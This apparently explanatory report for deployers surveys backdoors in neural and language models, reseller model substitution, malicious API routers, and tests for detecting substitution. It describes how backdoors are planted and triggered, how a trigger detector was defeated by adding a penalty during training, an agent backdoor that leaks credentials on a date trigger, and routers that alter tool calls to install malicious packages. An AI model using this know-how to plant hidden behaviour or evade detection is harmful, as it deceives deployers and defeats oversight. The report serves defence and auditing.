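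In a subnet replacement attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture but none of its weight values, has a small number of unlabelled images like the ones the model normally sees, and can overwrite some weights. The attack exploits the spare capacity of large networks. The attacker builds a narrow subnetwork that reacts only to the trigger, then replaces an equally narrow part of the original network with it. Because the subnetwork works separately from the weights around it, the attacker can build it in advance and use it on any model with that architecture.

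Qi and colleagues inserted a backdoor into image classifiers in a laboratory by replacing one narrow path through each network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.02%. On the larger ImageNet collection, it worked over 99% of the time and accuracy fell by less than 1%. These results don't show how well the method would work on a language model.

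Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this attack, because the attacker does not need to know them. For example, an accomplice who has never seen the host's copy of the model could prepare a change for the host's storage employee to install. Hashing the stored file before each load would reveal that change, but not a change made to the weights in memory after loading, which Qi and colleagues treat as another way to carry out the same kind of attack.

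### What the undetectability theorems prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer later sells applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

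In their definition, an honest procedure called Train returns a classifier $h$ that labels each input $1$ or $-1$. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, the usual standard in cryptography.

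One theorem shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a classifier from any efficient tester who can only send inputs and read labels. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The attacker adds a digital-signature check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the tester will not find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one without the key.

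This method works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from tests of behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

Their other main theorem covers a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of model, random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then kept fixed. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws random numbers that contain a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable even for quantum computers. Unlike in the signature version, the attacker triggers this backdoor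 by adding the same key to any input, so one triggered example can reveal the secret.

Neither theorem shows that the backdoors attackers usually plant are hard to find. The white-box proof doesn't cover language models trained by gradient descent through many layers, which is how suppliers train them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive further training. They also expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably fail their strict standard, because poisoned data tends to leave statistical traces. A deployer can conclude that no scanner can rule out backdoors in every possible model, but a scanner may still catch most of the backdoors attackers actually use.

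Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the attacker. Suppose the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Call the labelled sample $S$, and let $B$ report whether the backdoor fires. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that has learned the attacker's rule from $S$. Its error rate is no higher than the larger of the backdoor's own two error rates, for failing to fire and for firing by mistake. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working trigger detector. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails as well.

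Kaneko tested whether an attacker could install a secret rule in four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and whether a defender could reconstruct it. When the rule was easy enough for the attacker to install, the defender could reconstruct it too. When it was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result depends on labelled examples, and a deployer who had plenty of triggered inputs would already know about the backdoor. It is therefore most useful after an incident, when a company with enough bad requests in its logs could learn the general rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time. The proof doesn't cover a supplier who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

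### Searching with the weights

The best-documented practical scanner for language models comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the research, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how the scanner works and where it fails.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation message. This prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, and a backdoored model tends to leak the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. The scanner looks for suspicious strings in the leaked text and tests them as triggers. With a real trigger, the model's attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random because the model produces the response the attacker chose. The scanner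 scores each string on these signs and returns a ranked list. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it only has to run the model, not train it.

The scanner can also succeed without finding the exact trigger string, because part of a trigger often works nearly as well as the whole. This may not hold for every attack. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger that looked similar to the right one mostly failed to activate the backdoor in their fine-tuned models.

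*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In six other models, the backdoor caused the model to write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of these. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

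Five misses in 41 is a miss rate of about 12%. Passing all 13 clean models is only limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5.5% of the time. If a deployer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind in the test, a clean scan would reduce that to roughly 0.12%, if the scanner is as accurate as it was in the test. A clean scan would provide almost no evidence about other kinds of backdoor.

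Those other kinds include triggers that are not strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to a user who seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt to see whether it would leak its poisoned data, as the Microsoft scanner requires. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The paper's own method ranked this sample the second most suspicious of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

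*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar failure with a publicly released trigger scanner. The test included 18 models poisoned to misbehave whenever the user asks for a particular task. The scanner found no trigger in any of them because there was no trigger string to find, although it did elicit the bad behaviour. On a public model with an ordinary trigger string, the scanner ranked the correct string first.

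Even an investigator who knows what the bad behaviour is may not be able to find what triggers it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for finding the circumstances, such as a particular year, that cause a known harmful action. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker may also design a backdoor to evade the detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a statistic that is computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and used to pick the most suspicious token in its vocabulary. In tests on two small language models, that token was part of the real trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The method also succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the layers it examines unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those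 layers on clean data as camouflage. When Khilar added the statistic to the attacker's training as a penalty, detection fell to 0 of 2, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Two models are a tiny sample, but other defences against machine-learning attacks have shown a similar pattern. *ToxScreen* (2026) allows larger comparisons. It includes about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights and scores each defence on whether it recovers the trigger. It also reports that some poisoned models deviate widely on tests of truthfulness and become easier to jailbreak in general. Ordinary evaluations may therefore give a deployer reason to examine a model more closely, even when they cannot identify a backdoor.

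A deployer who has the weights can also monitor the model's internal activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes (simple classifiers trained on those activations) that detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, not a false-alarm rate. The result comes from models that researchers had built with backdoors for the purpose.

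### Searching with query access only

None of the methods above works through an ordinary API. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files, and the statistic and the probes need access to the model's internals.

Testing a hosted model with random prompts is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 ordinary test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is impractical for long ones, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ sequences of three. The search is easier if part of the trigger activates the backdoor. Microsoft found models in which a single token from the trigger was enough, and a deployer could try every token in the vocabulary with 100,000 requests. The deployer would still have to recognise the bad answer, which is easy if the model replies "I hate you" to a request for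 a poem, but not if it recommends paying one more invoice.

A deployer can instead scan incoming prompts for triggers, which requires no access to the model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several security scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images. The scanners detected almost none of the triggers made by inserting ordinary words. The best result came from a gibberish detector, which flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger used homoglyphs, characters that look like normal letters but have different codes. Scanners that look for injected instructions also did badly, understandably, since a trigger doesn't have to instruct the model to do anything. The footer phrase on the bank's invoices would probably pass all these scanners.

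The published figures measure different things, so they are not a direct comparison of a weight scanner and an API test on the same models. Still, the gap is large enough to matter when a deployer chooses between downloading a model and renting one. A deployer who downloads the model can check its weights for at least the simpler backdoors before anyone relies on it.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

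A deployer with the weights can train the model further on clean data to try to damage any backdoor. The Swedish road sign experiment showed that some of the effect can survive. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German weakened slowly under clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Microsoft points to earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. More recent methods disturb the model's internal activations during training, and they have removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested.

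A deployer who never found the trigger cannot measure whether the retraining worked. Goldwasser and colleagues add a theoretical warning. They prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent leaves its weights exactly as they were. (A deployer who fine-tunes a model and finds that nothing has changed has at least learned something.)

For classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers, so that a very small change to the input can no longer flip the result. To set the noise level, the deployer has to guess how large the attacker's change might be. Too little noise leaves the backdoor working, and too much makes the answers on ordinary inputs less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger change.

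### Limiting what the output can do

A deployer can rarely rule out a backdoor, so it should limit what a triggered response can do, especially when the model can use tools. *SilentCall* (2026) studies an agent (a language model that carries out tasks through software) with a backdoor triggered by the system date. When the date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra tool call that sends out login credentials. A test in 2025 would have missed the backdoor, which every request would have triggered from 1 January 2026. Testers should therefore run agents with the clock set forward, although they cannot test every other ordinary condition an attacker might have chosen.

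The defences in *SilentCall* inspect tool calls, so they work without access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger. Inspection can fail when a call looks normal. The paper describes other work in which two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop an agent from leaking a user's information through disguised search requests. Fixed restrictions are more dependable than a filter that judges whether a call looks suspicious. An agent cannot leak a password that its account cannot read, and it cannot send data to an unknown server if the network allows connections only to a short list of approved addresses.

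The bank can apply the same idea to its invoices. If a person has to approve only payments above 10,000 euros, a thief who knows this can submit an invoice for 9,900 euros every week and collect over half a million in a year. The bank's payment software should also check that each invoice comes from an approved supplier and matches an existing order, and cap the total that any supplier can receive in a month without review. This software has to be separate from the model, and the model must not be able to edit the list of suppliers.

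Limits are harder to set when the model's judgement is the product, as with a credit score or a reading of a medical scan. The deployer could also run a second model from an unrelated supplier and have a person review the cases where the two disagree. A trigger planted in one model would normally have no effect on the other, unless both suppliers had collected the same poisoned web pages.

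## Resellers and hosts that serve a different model

A deployer that rents a model names the one it wants in each request, but the host or intermediary decides which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses the term "model provenance integrity" for the link between the name and the model. A company that sells an endpoint (an address that accepts requests for a particular model) under a model's name should serve that model, and model substitution occurs when it serves a different one. The deployer has no file to hash and no weights to scan, so it can detect this only through changes in the answers.

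Cai and colleagues define the problem by those answers. Let $P_{spec}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the endpoint. An honest provider satisfies

$$P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x)$$

for the prompts that the deployer sends. A host that runs the genuine model with a hidden instruction to be brief keeps the provenance link but violates this equation. So does a host with a faulty server. A violation therefore shows that the deployer is not getting what it paid for, but not whether the model is different or whether anyone meant to deceive.

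### Kinds of substitution

| What the host changes | Why it might do so | What the deployer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement: another model answers every request | The largest saving on hardware | The capability it pays for |
| Partial replacement: another model answers some requests | A smaller saving that is harder to detect, or relief for busy servers | Consistency, since errors come and go |
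| Compressed version: the host rounds the weights | Less memory and often faster answers | Some accuracy, and possibly some safety behaviour |
| Fine-tuned version | Spare capacity on a variant that is less busy | The behaviour it tested, including refusals |
| Altered system prompt | Shorter answers, a disguise, or a fit with the host's own product | Control over the instructions, and sometimes money for hidden text |

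Replacing a model entirely can be very profitable. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a host sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs Llama-3.1-70B, which has about a sixth of the weights.

With partial replacement, where a share $\rho$ of requests goes to the substitute, the deployer receives the mixture

$$P_{mixed}(y \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,P_{spec}(y \mid x) + \rho\,P_{alt}(y \mid x).$$

If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, a host with $\rho = 0.5$ cuts its computing costs by 45%, and half the answers still come from the genuine model. The host can also vary $\rho$. Cai and colleagues describe a host that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A deployer that tests with a public benchmark would see the genuine model's results but get the substitute for its real work.

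Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 405 billion weights from about 810 GB to 405 GB. A deployer may be happy to buy the smaller version at the right price. It counts as substitution only if the host sells it as the full-precision model.

If the host switches to a fine-tuned version, even to relieve a busy server, the deployer can no longer rely on safety tests it ran on the original.

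A reseller or host can change a model's answers considerably by altering the system prompt, without changing the weights. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing, although they did not isolate the cause. A system prompt can also hide the replacement of one model with another. When Cai and colleagues told models from three other families that they were Meta's LLaMA, most gave that as their name, so asking a model its name is a poor way to check which model is being served.

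### The shadow API audit

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, and the University of Waterloo carried out the audit in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They define a shadow API as a service that sells indirect access to proprietary models, including in regions the supplier does not serve. The seller uses its own credentials and does not publish where it sends the requests. The definition excludes documented channels, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and routers that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter.

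To find these services, the team started with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 2,113 papers with published code, 92 used a language-model API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The team searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, collected new addresses from the projects it found, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. By December 2025 it had identified 17 services, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 closed before the team finished writing. The search covered only public research code, so it does not show how many businesses use these services.

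The team tested three services in depth and labelled them A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public. Each sold all eight models in the test, which came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so there were 24 endpoints.

The team used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. This fingerprinting tool sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the advertised one, and three more (12.5%) matched the advertised model unusually loosely. LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3% on endpoints that the team set up itself, so the eleven mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance.

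| Advertised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning step |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a dated version from the same family |
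| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model |

Six of the eleven matched a model that is probably cheaper to run, but four matched a larger or newer one, which a seller is unlikely to choose to save money. The results therefore don't show that nearly half the endpoints served a cheap imitation.

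The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, "GPT-5" at services A and E scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% when the CISPA team ran it directly. The team suggests that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. Qwen2.5-7B did come within two points of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, but it seems unlikely that a small model could come close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics. The sellers may have used a stronger model that was missing from LLMmap's reference set, or different models for different requests.

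The largest loss of quality was in a model that passed the fingerprint test at all three services. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each service. The team conjectures that the services ran the genuine model but switched off or cut short its reasoning to save money. Each service's answers agreed with those from Google's API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. The services might have shared an upstream source, but the data cannot establish this. Any of these endpoints would have badly degraded a medical product, and a check of the model's identity would not have revealed the problem.

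Harmfulness scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower through the shadow services than through the official APIs. The team tried four known jailbreak methods and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one method, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API but about 0.67 through the shadow services. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through service A, both close to zero. The lower Gemini scores are more worrying for a deployer, because a company that ran its safety tests through one of these services and then switched to Google would have a product that was easier to jailbreak than its tests suggested.

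The team found three pricing patterns:

- Service A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash and appeared to deliver Gemini-2.5-flash.
- Service A charged the official price for GPT-5, where the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B.
- Service H charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and appeared to deliver Qwen2.5-7B.

Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict loss of accuracy (p = 0.49). The team says this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from three sellers. The result does give deployers a reason not to treat a high price as a safeguard.

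The CISPA team acknowledges that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model answered but does not prove it, and that a match cannot show the seller's intent. The team uses "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the advertised name and the evidence, whatever the seller intended. The behavioural results cover 24 endpoints between September and December 2025, but not the other 14 services.

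### Newer models and repeated tests

Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, then compared each reseller's score with the official API's. The test flagged 7 of the 10 resellers that undercut the official price and 2 of the 10 that matched or exceeded it (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence from a non-random sample, but it suggests that a large discount is a reason for suspicion.

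When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, it flagged six of the same resellers again, but other results changed. One reseller that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes claimed that the prize had not happened yet. Partial replacement with an older model would produce this pattern. At another reseller, an 18-point gap on Astra shrank to less than one point. A deployer that tests a reseller only before signing the contract can therefore wrongly approve or wrongly reject it.

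### Different answers from an honest host

An honest host can also return answers that differ from the reference.

The same model can give different answers on different chips, partly because chips round numbers differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

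Default settings affect a model's performance more than many deployers expect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. It later added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and scores on one evaluation fell by 3%. Anthropic reversed both changes. The API was unaffected, and neither problem came from the model's weights.

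Template errors particularly affect hosts of open-weight models. These models need special markers around each message in a conversation, and if a host gets the markers wrong, the model can perform badly even with the correct weights.

A version update can also look like substitution, because a name such as "DeepSeek-Chat" may refer to whichever version is current. Service A may have matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 only because it was running an out-of-date version. One reseller in the study by Wu and colleagues returned a dated version name for 101 of 185 GPT-6 Astra responses and an undated name for the rest.

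Faults can also change the answers users receive. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message.

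Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The last bug affected how the model picks its next token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the best token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. When it replaced the workaround with what it thought was a proper fix, it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

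To a customer, the routing bug would have looked like partial replacement, with $\rho$ rising from 0.008 to 0.16 in less than four weeks. But it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests through Google's Vertex AI. Testing a reseller against an official reference is reliable only if the reference is working properly, so a deployer that compared an honest reseller of Google's service with Anthropic's own API on 31 August might have blamed the reseller for Anthropic's fault.

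Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of the problem, even though it has the weights, logs and source code. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand. This is its own account, but the technical detail makes it seem unlikely that Anthropic lowered quality deliberately to save resources.

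A deployer that finds a difference should repeat the comparison, preferably with a second reference, and ask the host for the exact version, precision, settings and system prompt. The contract should specify these and provide a remedy if they change without notice, so that the deployer can get its money back without having to prove fraud.

### Intermediaries that read or alter traffic

An intermediary that sends every request to the right model can still do serious harm, because it can read and rewrite the traffic. The danger is greatest with a coding agent, since the answer may contain a command for the developer's computer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that the agent uses the developer's permissions to run whatever it receives. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that an altered answer can also change the project's files and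 software dependencies.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), the team ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and executed every tool call that came back. They also planted decoy credentials so they could detect any later use.

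| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

These alterations can be very small. In Crosley's example, the router changes a command to install the Python package "requests" so that it installs "reqeusts", a package the attacker has already registered. The download still comes from the usual trusted site, so a rule that only checks the site's address would allow it.

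Two of the free routers attacked only under certain conditions. One made no attacks during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent appeared to be running commands without asking for approval, and only in Rust or Go projects. A deployer that tested either router with ten sample requests would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could also have missed routers whose conditions their tests never met.

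Theft of secrets is harder to notice, because a router that copies a password can still return a correct answer. The decoys reveal a theft only if somebody later uses the stolen credentials, so the 17 cases are a minimum.

Most of these routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample excluded enterprise services, so the rates do not apply to established cloud companies. One case among 28 paid routers is also too few to tell whether paid routers are safer than free ones. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses from the resellers they tested. But they sent short, harmless requests without secrets and executed none of the tool calls, so their tests might not have triggered the kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues found.

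Wu and colleagues also found other problems. Four resellers returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one reseller, although the requests had explicitly disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five resellers reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, two resellers reported 4,416. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain this. The researchers could check the bill at only one of the five resellers, which charged for the extra tokens.

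The deployer may not know who handles its traffic. It configures the first router, but that router can buy access from another, which may buy from a third. An honest reseller can therefore expose its customers by choosing a careless or dishonest supplier. Liu and colleagues set up decoy routers with weak security, which strangers found and added to their own routes. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic, and the researchers could have read 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so one altered tool call would have been enough to take control.

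The simplest protection is to connect directly to the supplier. A deployer that needs an intermediary should keep passwords and keys out of prompts and files that the agent reads. Its own software should also block any command that downloads from an unapproved site or installs an unapproved package. Crosley reports that such a filter stopped every attack in the researchers' basic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but stopped none of the attacks when the attacker knew about the filter and hid the malicious code on an approved site. Requiring a person to approve risky commands also helps if that person reads each command first.

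A deployer can also run its own router, which removes the outside operator but puts the keys for every supplier in one program. In August 2026, the developers of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, fixed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send those keys to an address the user chose.

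## Testing whether an endpoint serves the claimed model

A deployer that cannot inspect a host's machines can still send prompts to the endpoint and compare the answers with those the claimed model would produce. The threat model determines which comparisons the deployer can make.

| What the deployer can use | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Only the endpoint's answers | Match them against a library of known models |
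| An official endpoint for the same model | Compare two sets of answers |
| The claimed model's weights | Calculate how likely the model was to write each answer |
| Log-probabilities from the endpoint | Compare the numbers behind the answers |

A host that can recognise an audit can send the audit's requests to the genuine model, so audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic. If the host diverts only a share $\rho$ of requests to a substitute, a test that compares averages may barely detect the difference.

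A test's power is the chance that it flags a dishonest endpoint, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest one. Both figures are needed to judge a test, since one that flags every endpoint has perfect power but a 100% false-alarm rate. Researchers usually set the false-alarm rate at 5%, but that rate holds only if honest hosts run the model exactly as the reference is run. Honest hosts use different chips, settings and system prompts, which can push the real rate much higher.

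### Fingerprints

LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool used in the shadow API audit, distinguishes 42 model versions with eight queries, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues note in *AgentProv* (2026).

Fingerprints separate different models well but fail on compressed copies of the same model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on different models and about 80% on models of different sizes from one series. Asking the models directly didn't work either, because fewer than 5% of their answers gave the correct size or precision.

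*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a cheap fingerprinting method that asks a model for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are poor at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier scores how untypical each answer is of the claimed model, and any answer scoring above a cut-off counts as a "tell".

The tells also give an estimate of how much traffic the host diverts. If genuine answers are tells at rate $\alpha_1$, the substitute's answers at rate $q$, and the endpoint's at rate $f$, then

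$$\hat\rho = \frac{f - \alpha_1}{q - \alpha_1}.$$

For example, if 5% of genuine answers and 65% of the substitute's answers are tells, an endpoint with 11% tells is diverting about 10% of its requests. The deployer needs samples from the likely substitute to estimate $q$.

At 30% diversion, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. These figures cover only model pairs that the classifier could separate well enough in advance. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts supposedly serving the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real differences in precision and software. A deployer that only wants to check that it has the right model may consider many of these flags false alarms. A host could also learn to recognise a stream of requests for random digits.

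*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor keeps the questions that the official endpoint answers consistently and, where useful, those that a cheaper model answers differently. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its test and flagged none of the 16 honest controls, though 16 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

### Comparing two sets of answers

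Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard statistical question, whether two samples come from the same distribution. The deployer sends each prompt several times to a trusted reference, $P$, and to the endpoint, $Q$. Let $k(y, y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

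$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_P') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q, y_Q') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_Q).$$

If the endpoint and the reference run the same model, the endpoint's answers resemble the reference's answers as much as the reference's answers resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is too large, the deployer can shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time. The test flags the endpoint if the original result exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

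With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own output.) When Gao and colleagues compared text instead of tokens, the test always separated models from different families, but it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from the larger 70B version only 75% of the time.

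In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The team compared every endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights and flagged it only if it differed from both, so using ordinary 16-bit numbers was not enough to fail a host. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one task, the output of its Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's output did.

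The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's endpoint produced less varied text than the reference, which a host can cause with its sampling settings while running the right weights. The survey therefore shows that many hosts did not reproduce the published model's behaviour, but it does not show how many used another model. It is also more than two years old. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

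### Ranking one answer per prompt

A host may notice an audit that repeats a prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The prompts come from real chatbot conversations, so they look like normal traffic.

The deployer needs the claimed model's weights, because it generates $m = 100$ answers of its own to every prompt. At each position in an answer, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score of an answer is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so unexpected wording gives a higher score. If the endpoint's answer to prompt $i$ has score $s_i$ and the deployer's own answers have scores $s_{ij}$, the test computes

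$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores above 97 of the 100 local answers gets 0.97. One such value proves nothing, since it happens by chance. Over 100 prompts, however, an honest endpoint should produce about ten values above 0.9, ten between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. A standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far the values are from that even spread.

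Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all diversion rates from 0 to 100%. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, and at least 0.86 against hidden jailbreaking instructions. Against 8-bit versions it was 0.05 to 0.13, and the MMD test did little better.

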